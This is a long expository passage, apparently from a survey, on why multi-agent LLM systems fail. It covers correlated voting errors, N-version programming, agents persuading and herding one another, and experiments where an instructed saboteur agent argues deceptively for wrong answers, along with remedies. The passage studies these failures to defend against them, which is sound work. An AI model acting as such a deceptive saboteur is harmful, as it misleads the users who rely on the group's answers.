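A protocol can also produce a wrong result while following its own rules. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found an example in their own system, in which agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Suppose eight honest agents vote five to three that the evidence is insufficient. Two saboteurs vote that it supports the claim, which makes the vote five to five. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the system issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. The four-line fix requires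 a lead of at least one vote.

This kind of failure does not require saboteurs. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of agents that must approve changes to a computer system. An operator asks them to give a read-only account write access. Every agent receives the same evidence, votes once, signs its vote and answers on time. Enough of them approve the change, even though it breaks a rule meant to keep two parts of the system separate. Classical theory counts all these agents as honest because it assumes that a component that follows the protocol also judges correctly whether an action is allowed.

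He and Yu therefore supplement f with the maximum number of honest agents likely to approve the same wrong action. Suppose ten agents vote, one may be a saboteur, and an action needs seven approvals. A wrong action then passes if the saboteur and six honest agents approve it. Requiring nine approvals makes this less likely, but two agents can then block a correct action by rejecting it or failing to answer. The developer has to use past decisions to estimate how often each kind of error occurs, and allow for correlated failures if all the agents run on the same model.

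## Voting among agents that make the same mistakes

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without communicating. A standard way to get reliable results from unreliable components is to run several and take the majority result. With LLM agents, a developer asks several agents the same question separately, and an ordinary program counts the answers. This works well if the agents make different mistakes, but shared mistakes can produce a wrong majority even when no agent is malicious.

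### How shared errors weaken a majority

Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose all three agents share half of their errors. On 5% of questions, perhaps because the wording is misleading, all of them are wrong. On the other 95%, each agent is wrong independently with probability q. Each agent's total error rate is still 10%, so q must be 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The majority is then wrong with probability

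0.05 + 0.95 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.058

That is 5.8%, about twice the rate for independent errors. Adding agents does not help much, because voting can correct only the errors that the agents do not share.

| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

A rough measure of this loss is the effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts at a problem are worth only 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same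 1,000 items, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The formula does not account for whether the wrong answers match. If four of ten agents correctly answer 72 and the other six give six different wrong numbers, 72 gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can succeed on open-ended problems even when most agents are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so voting fails when most agents are wrong.

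### N-version programming

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Running three identical computers protects against worn-out parts, because parts rarely wear out at the same moment. But if all three run the same program, they have the same bugs and fail on the same inputs. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification. All the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. This assumes that separate teams make different mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the success of redundant hardware does not show this, because design mistakes are not random events, whereas parts wearing out are.

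The method was expensive, so mainly builders of safety-critical systems used it. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings, and Swedish State Railways had two to control signals around Gothenburg. Two programs cannot form a majority, so if they disagreed, the Airbus system disconnected itself after a delay and the railway system turned the signals red. This works only if the system has a safe state to fall back on.

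*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

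The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, roughly a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics rather than the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. The shared faults they analysed all occurred at both universities, so keeping the teams apart did not prevent them.

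Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it.

### The same experiment with coding agents

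Coding agents have made it easy to write a program many times, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used 23 models in five agent products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 versions on the same million random inputs.

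Their failures were not independent either. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three versions and counted the inputs on which at least two failed.

| | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Largest number of failures | 10,469 | 419 |
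| Share without any failure | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |

Voting thus cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, even though the failures were correlated. It helped because the versions shared only some of their faults. The worst version accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version average. It failed mostly on inputs that the other versions handled correctly, so the other two versions in a group of three usually outvoted it.

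Voting could do much less about a mistake that many versions shared. One part of the task is to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

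The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on all 419 if it includes at least two of the 18. This is true of 31% of groups, which gives an average of about 130 failures per group. If failures had been independent, the average would have been only about 0.3. In this pattern, voting reduces the chance of the shared mistake only from 37.5% for a single version to 31% for a group of three.

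Voting helped only because most versions did not make the mistake. If 30 of the 48 had made it, a randomly chosen version would have had it 62.5% of the time, and a majority of three randomly chosen versions would have had it 69% of the time. The experiment covers only one small program, which each combination of model and language wrote once, so most versions could share a mistake on another task.

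### When one model beats the vote

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a case in which majority voting did worse than the best model. They tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored higher than the majority vote.

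If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on at least 98% of questions. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable with only three wrong options, but many of the hardest questions also had a feature that misled nearly every model. Some of these questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent to be in the training data. Models also tended to pick a specific option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

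On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, from which Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer but voting cannot recover it. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen programs guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

The same measure is more informative on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Neither voting nor any other method of choosing among their answers could therefore score above 94.8%.

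The legal and programming results are compatible, since in both studies voting beat the average member but not the best one. The average member scored about 75% on the legal questions. In the programming experiment, no group could do better than the versions that never failed. Voting is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell in advance which agent is best. A developer who has a benchmark like the Colombian one can use the model that scores highest on it.

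### Wrong answers treated as crashes

In January 2026, the company Lyzr made a much more optimistic proposal. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents. A program groups answers with similar meanings and picks the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports that this reduces errors from 5% of steps to 3.4 per million steps, the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing.

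The design treats model errors as crash faults, on the grounds that models do not try to defeat the vote. Classical protocols can tolerate f crash faults with 2f+1 components, but they require 3f+1 for Byzantine faults. A wrong answer is not a crash fault, even if nobody intended it, because a crashed component never sends anything wrong. If three of five agents crash, any answer from the other two is still correct, whereas if three give the same wrong answer, the vote adopts it.

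Here, 2f+1 agents are enough, but for a different reason. All agents send their answers to one trusted program, so no agent can tell different things to different recipients, and f+1 right answers outvote f wrong ones. But it is hard to be sure that no more than f agents will be wrong at once, and much harder when agents make the same mistakes.

Patel and colleagues assume that agents' errors are independent and rarely the same. They put an upper bound of 1/(n − 1) on the probability that all the wrong agents agree, where n is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the bound is 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability at all.

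The paper also contains a formula for correlated errors:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of a single agent, P is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent, and ρ is the correlation between errors. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million steps. They conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99. But by their formula, the correlation must be below about 0.00005 to reach 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents.

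The figure of 3.4 per million also comes from the formula for independent errors, according to the paper's appendix, and not from counting observed errors. For 13 agents, however, that formula gives about 1 per million. Showing by experiment that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take roughly 900,000 steps without an error. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption in N-version programming when failures have to be extremely rare.

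### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

Instead of assuming independence, a developer can measure how far a group of agents falls short of it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published such a method in July 2026. Their measure, *redundancy effectiveness*, is

(result of the vote − average result of its members) / (result expected with independent errors − average result of its members)

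A value of 1 means that voting delivers the whole gain that independence would allow, and 0 means that it delivers none.

Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Of the programs that passed all three basic tests, 88% were fully correct. Majority votes among five of these programs were fully correct 91% of the time. The effectiveness was 0.44, so independent errors would have raised that 91% to about 95%.

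| Groups of three programs | Redundancy effectiveness |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two different models | 0.44 |

Groups that mixed languages or prompts also reached 0.44, so mixing models made the largest difference and mixing prompts made hardly any. Adding more programs from the same model did not help; groups of five reached only 0.24.

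Part of the shortfall may arise because the calculation assumes that all tests of a program are equally hard. Even unrelated programs tend to fail together on the hardest tests, so this part may have little to do with how similar the models are. The cause makes no difference to the user, since the vote is wrong either way.

As with the legal questions, no group beat the best single model. GPT-OSS was right 98% of the time alone and 97% in groups with GPT-4.1-mini, its strongest partner. The study did not include the largest models, and Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

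### Different models and different specifications

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *monoculture collapse* for cases where agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. In its example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents are all versions of one model. When criminals find a wording that this model misjudges, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

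Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the models learn from overlapping data with similar methods. Choosing models for their measured diversity helps a little more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 there. They left more questions unanswered, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

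Giving several copies of one model different instructions is cheaper, but it does not seem to work. *Model Capability Dominates* tried this on competition mathematics, telling some copies to start with small cases and others to work backwards, and found no benefit. This is consistent with the programming study, where prompts had a small effect.

Different models can still misread the same request. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the specification didn't say how to measure an angle, and some Gemini versions used a method that disagreed with the reference program in borderline cases. One remedy is to write more than one specification. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that produced two independent formal specifications and checked mathematically that they agreed before any programming began. Another project used three specification languages, but the same person wrote all three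 documents, so all three could contain the same misunderstandings.

A developer could similarly have two agents restate a user's request separately and ask the user about any differences. Neither Ron and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues tested separate specifications. Such specifications would probably help with ambiguous requests but not with the circle mistake, which came from incorrect geometry.

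### Tests in place of votes

A *recovery block*, a 1970s alternative to N-version programming, uses a test instead of a vote. The system runs one version of a program and checks its output with an acceptance test. If the output fails, the system runs another version. A single correct version is enough, even if all the others make the same mistake, as long as the test catches it.

Random tests often miss such mistakes. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the circle mistake got through the acceptance tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment. A single test of whether the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 6 would have caught it. The expected result should come from somewhere other than the agents that write the program, because an agent that confuses the two circles may put the same mistake into the test.

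Many questions have no simple test. For these, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes checking the agents' reasoning instead of only counting their answers. For example, if a legal answer cites an article of law, a program can look up the article, and an agent or a lawyer can compare it with the answer. The lookup would catch an invented article even if every agent cited it.

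Votes can still help by showing where agents disagree. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, five agents split three to two over whether a security problem was critical, and a human reviewed the case. Like a disagreement between the two programs on the A310, the split showed that at least one answer was wrong. Agreement is less informative. On the 341 items where the nine judges on the panel were either all right or all wrong, they were all wrong on 15%.

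## Agents that persuade one another

The agents in those votes never saw one another's answers, but agents in a discussion do, so a wrong answer can spread from one to the next. In a classical protocol, a correct component changes its value only when a fixed rule requires it, such as "adopt the value that most components reported", and the protocol's correctness proof accounts for every such change. A faulty LLM agent can persuade correct ones to adopt its wrong answer, so f, the number of faulty agents, can grow during a run.

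### One conversion among seven agents

Under the 3f+1 bound, a group of seven agents can tolerate two saboteurs. If a decision requires five votes, any two groups of five share at least one correct agent, and the five correct agents can reach a decision without the saboteurs. But if the saboteurs convince one of the five, three agents support the wrong answer, and tolerating three would take a group of ten.

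| Agents converted | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Result with five votes required | Result by simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | No decision | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | No decision | Wrong |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |

The first conversion ends the group's liveness, and the third makes the group adopt the saboteurs' answer. The converted agents still follow the protocol, reporting their answers honestly and sending everyone the same message, so a check for contradictory messages would not find them.

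Each agent that adopts a wrong answer also makes others more likely to adopt it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models answer questions alone and then again after reading what other agents had supposedly answered. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models switched to the wrong answer on 11.2% of the questions they had first got right when one peer gave it, and on 22.8% when four peers all gave it. On SimpleQA, which asks for facts that a model can only recall, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%.

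The nearest classical model is a virus that spreads between computers, which Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung analysed in 1991. Their protocols limit how many machines the virus controls at any one time and regularly restart machines from a clean copy. An agent could likewise go back to its first answer, but it would lose any correction it had learned from other agents.

### Waiting for agreement that lasts

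*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Aegean, a protocol for agents that change their answers. In the paper's example, three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

Aegean works in rounds:

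1. A leader sends the task to all agents, and each replies with an answer and its reasoning.
2. Once a majority has replied, the leader sends these answers and the reasoning to everyone.
3. Each agent writes a new answer in the light of what it has read.
4. The leader repeats steps 2 and 3 until enough agents have agreed for long enough.

With three agents, the default quorum is two votes, and an answer must keep that quorum for two rounds in a row to win. In the example, 17 has two votes in the first round, but 13 has two in the second. The count then restarts for 13, which wins if it keeps two votes in the third round. Once the software has a result, it cancels any model calls still running.

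Classical consensus accepts any value that a correct component proposed, however bad. Aegean's stricter validity condition requires the result to be at least as good as the best first answer within some majority of the agents. If most agents are strong, every majority includes a strong one, so the condition guarantees a strong answer. Otherwise it guarantees little. In the example, the first two agents are a majority and both began with 17, so even 17 would meet the condition.

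Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a system that waited for every agent in each round and stopped only at a round limit. The 20-fold speedup occurred on a heavily loaded server with a limit of six rounds. With commercial models such as GPT-5 mini, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the slower system's. On olympiad mathematics, it solved 47% of problems, compared with 49.5% for the slower system and 18% for the best single model.

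On school-level mathematics, the stability rule raised accuracy from 85%, when the first majority was accepted, to about 98%, when the majority had to hold for two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. But the rule only removes short-lived agreement, so Aegean still returns a wrong answer if two agents hold it for two rounds.

The proof that answers never get worse assumes that an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them, and that agents may crash but never lie. The example breaks the first assumption, because the second agent still answers 17 after reading the reasoning for 13.

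### How much an exchange can help

Ruan and colleagues tested the first assumption by pairing a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. Each model first answered alone, then read the other's answer and reasoning and answered again. GSM8K is a school-level mathematics test, and AIME is a competition-level one.

| Test | Model | Right before | Right after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
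| GSM8K | Llama 3.1-8B | 88% | 96% | 17 of 100 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 98% | 1 of 100 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1-8B | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 63% | 1 of 100 |
| AIME | Llama 3.1-8B | 3% | 54.4% | 70 of 90 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 72% | 10 of 90 |

Persuasion helped the weak model. On MMLU, Llama changed 64 answers and gained 36 points, so at most 14 of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A rule against changing answers would have prevented this gain.

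Ruan and colleagues conclude that agents adopt another agent's reasoning only when it is better than their own. The experiment can't show this, because Llama's partner was always a stronger model. If Llama had copied every answer from DeepSeek-R1 without reading the reasoning, it would have scored 98% on GSM8K and 70% on AIME, more than it did.

On MMLU, Llama did better than it would have by copying. If its final right answers all came from one of the two models, at least 79 of the 100 questions had a right answer available. Under the assumption, DeepSeek-R1 should also have reached 79%, but it changed one answer and stayed at 63%. It may have ignored good answers along with bad ones.

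### Misled more easily than corrected

A fairer test gives the same model partners that are wrong as well as partners that are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1-8B and three other small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read six simulated peer answers and answered again. The peer answers were all correct, all wrong, or split between three correct answers and three different wrong ones.

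The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when their peers gave mixed answers, and 62.9% when their peers were unanimously wrong. Right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Llama abandoned 79.6% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong, and corrected 59.0% of its wrong answers when all were right.

The difference is probably partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. The peers also gave answers without reasoning, while Aegean's agents exchange reasoning. But reasons do not seem to protect agents from wrong answers. When Hussain and Nielbo's wrong peers added a one-line reason, models followed them slightly more often on MMLU, 24.9% of the time instead of 22.8%. Adding a claim of certainty lowered the rate to 18.6%.

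### Experts who lose the argument

Agents can also make a good answer worse by compromising. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents survival puzzles from psychology, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. In one version, only one agent received the experts' reasons for the correct ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error on the Moon puzzle was 79% larger than that agent's error when it worked alone. Naming that agent as the expert in the prompt did not help, as the error was still 82% larger.

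The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater should not move up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent praised the argument but then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three puzzles, teams did worse the more their members compromised and better the more they deferred to the expert. Teams of eight did worse than teams of two. The agents in these puzzles ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small, old models.

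Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, some including GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table's last column shows the share of questions that at least one member could answer alone.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best member alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
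| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. These figures compare the "Discussion" column with the last column, which assumes that somebody always knows which member is right. The teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Naming the expert for each question helped on four benchmarks, but a developer would rarely know who the expert is.

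Discussion can also eliminate a correct view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared groups of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 that forecast 100 events traded on a prediction market. One question was whether US crude oil would hit a low of $100 a barrel in April, which it did. Three agents that forecast separately gave this an average probability of 58%. A group whose members criticised one another's forecasts arrived at 12%, and a group that had to converge arrived at 15%.

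In another case, the agents in the converging group started from different forecasts of an actress's chance of an award nomination and ended up at 35%. The other groups put her chance at 83% to 87%, and she was nominated.

Across all 100 questions, the separate forecasts had an average squared error of 0.159, compared with 0.170 after criticism and 0.181 after forced convergence. These differences could be due to chance, and the oil question accounts for about half of the gap between the separate forecasts and those made after criticism. Because the comparison is between separate groups, it also can't show directly that one of the debaters began with the right view of the oil price. The cases show that discussion can end in a confident error, but not how often it does.

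### Herding without arguments

Agents may follow one another even when nobody argues. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with LLM agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

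For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose independently. Eight populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and eight more also saw the songs listed by popularity. That makes 168,480 agents in total. The measure of herding was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations when agents see the counts and qᵢ is its share when they choose independently. A value of 0 means that the counts made no difference.

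The average divergence was about nine times the human figure with counts alone and four times with ranked lists. These ratios overstate how far the shares moved. If two songs would each get half the recommendations, a shift to 90:10 has about 4.5 times the divergence of a shift to 70:30 but moves the shares only twice as far.

Small early differences lasted. With ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 populations. Among the agents, it sometimes moved closer and sometimes further away, and with ranked lists the gap hardly changed on average. Aegean's stability rule would not detect this kind of error, since a herd's choice can persist for hundreds of turns.

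The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs while the agents read lyrics. Taste in music has no right answer, so the study measures departures from independent judgement rather than mistakes. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with ranked lists. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore herd less on this task, although Hashemi and colleagues warn that arguments and incentives could add pressure their agents did not face.

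### One liar among seven

Aegean's second assumption, that no agent lies, also matters. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested deception in a design called Mixture of Agents. Three agents write responses, three more read these and write their own, and a seventh reads the second group's responses and gives the final answer.

In one task, seven agents worked together to answer multiple-choice questions about a story. Six of them knew the right answers and each had part of the story, but they could give only supporting arguments, not the answer itself. The seventh had not read the story and had to choose the answer. When all the agents were honest, the system was right on 92.8% of questions. When one of the six argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the seventh agent achieved with no help.

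Removing the liar's response raised accuracy by 45 points, even though this also removed its part of the story. The false arguments therefore reduced accuracy far more than the missing information did.

This was the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. When every agent except the seventh had the whole story and Llama 3.1-70B gave the final answer, one liar only reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. On open-ended questions, a judge preferred the group's responses to a reference model's 49.2% of the time. With one liar, that fell to 37.9%, about the same as Llama alone.

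One faulty agent among seven is well within the 3f+1 bound, but the bound does not help because the seventh agent reads three responses and decides alone, without a vote.

Honest agents can pass on a lie. In a further test, with the whole story available, Wolf and colleagues made all three agents in the first group deceptive and kept the second group honest. The seventh agent read only the honest agents' responses but answered just 23.2% of questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The honest agents knew the right answers, but they had instructions to take the earlier responses into account. Accuracy was 64.2% when the deceptive agents were in the second group and had first read honest responses, which weakened their case.

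In the survival puzzles, by contrast, teams did hardly any worse when Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking. They suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's view as well as an expert's. Teams can compromise on a ranking by averaging, but this doesn't work when an agent has to choose one of four answers. Training agents to defer to experts instead of compromising might therefore make them easier to deceive.

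### What the remedies give up

A program can prevent conversions by collecting each agent's answer before the agent reads any others. In the forecasting study, separate forecasts also cost less, at $0.10 per question compared with $0.23 for mutual criticism. But the agents can no longer correct one another, and any errors they shared from the start remain. In Pappu and colleagues' benchmarks, voting without discussion always scored lower than discussion, and on Humanity's Last Exam it scored only half as high. A developer could instead store the first answers, let the agents talk, and call for a test or a human decision if the majority answer changes. That would catch harmful reversals, but it would also delay good ones like the change from 17 to 13.

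Hiding identities addresses a narrower problem. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how often an agent whose answer differed from a peer's then adopted the peer's answer, and how often it repeated its own. For one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first rate exceeded the second by 0.608 on MMLU. Removing the labels identifying the agent's own answer reduced the gap to 0.024.

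Both agents ran on the same model, so on average neither answer deserved more trust, and unbiased agents should show a gap near zero. That gap does not show whether they choose the right answer. Without labels, an agent can't give more weight to a known expert or less to a peer that has lied before. It can still see how many agents support an answer, which is enough to cause herding.

Limiting the number of rounds leaves less time for errors to spread, but a single exchange can cause most of the damage, as it did in Qu and colleagues' study, where models read their peers' answers only once. A strict limit also cuts off useful discussion. Ruan and colleagues found that agents needed about two rounds to converge on school mathematics and four on competition problems, so one limit does not suit both.

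Wolf and colleagues based their remedies on how Venice elected its doge, with alternating votes and random draws. One remedy runs the final agent on each of the seven combinations of the three responses it receives and takes the majority answer. This raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Four of the seven combinations still include the lying agent's response, which may explain why accuracy did not rise further.

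Another remedy sorts the responses into two groups by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group. Accuracy rose to 82%, but the filter would also discard a lone expert's response, and a saboteur whose text resembles the honest responses can get past it.

Telling agents to stand firm has a similar drawback. Hussain and Nielbo measured how each remedy changed two rates on MMLU: how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and how often it accepts its peers' right answer when its own is wrong.

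| Remedy | Keeps right answers | Accepts corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect before answering | +7.9 points | −15.3 points |
| Change only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Add a dissenter with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Work out the answer first, all subjects | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Work out the answer first, subjects where that is possible | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Work out the answer first, subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

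The reflection prompt loses almost two points of useful correction for every point of protection it adds. It therefore helps overall only if a model disagrees with wrong peers about twice as often as with right ones. Models followed a wrong majority 7.5 points less often when one peer dissented with the correct answer than when the peers were unanimously wrong.

Only working out the answer improved both rates, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can check an answer without relying on its peers. The gain disappeared on difficult science questions that the models usually got wrong even with reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up a fact or running a tool to help where reasoning cannot, but they have not tested this.

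A collective can also base decisions on evidence instead of leaving them to the agents' judgment. In a coding team, a program could let an agent replace a teammate's solution only if the new one passes a test that the old one fails. Changes would then follow a fixed rule again, as in a classical protocol, and a persuasive argument alone would not be enough to replace a solution. However, the team couldn't act on a good argument for which no test exists, and no test could have settled the oil forecast in advance.

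## False reports and claims nobody checks

A rule that relies on evidence, such as requiring new code to pass a test, works only if the evidence is genuine. In most collectives, much of the evidence is agents' own reports that they ran a test, sent an email or could not find a file. Classical distributed systems also rely on components' reports about themselves, but a component usually reports only that it is still running.

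### Detecting that a component has stopped

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, proposed a way around Fischer and colleagues' theorem, which rules out guaranteed consensus when slow and dead processes look the same. They gave each process its own failure detector, whose list of suspects may be wrong and may differ from other processes' lists. A process waits only until the message arrives or its detector suspects the sender, so it doesn't have to wait forever for a message from a dead process.

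Most failure detectors use *heartbeats*, messages that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Suppose server A expects a heartbeat from server B at least every ten seconds, but B is busy and its heartbeat arrives after 12 seconds. At ten seconds, A adds B to its list of suspected servers. When the heartbeat arrives, A removes B from the list and raises the time-out for B to 15 seconds to avoid repeating the mistake. If B has crashed, no further heartbeat arrives and B stays on the list.

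Two properties describe the quality of a detector:

- *Completeness*: the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes.
- *Accuracy*: the detector makes only limited mistakes about processes that have not crashed.

Completeness and accuracy are useless separately, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none. Chandra and Toueg proved that quite weak versions of both are enough for consensus, provided that a majority of processes do not crash. Each crashed process must eventually be suspected permanently by some correct process, and there must be at least one correct process that all correct processes eventually stop suspecting. If the detector does not meet these conditions, the processes may never decide, which is a loss of liveness, but safety still holds because they will not decide on different values.

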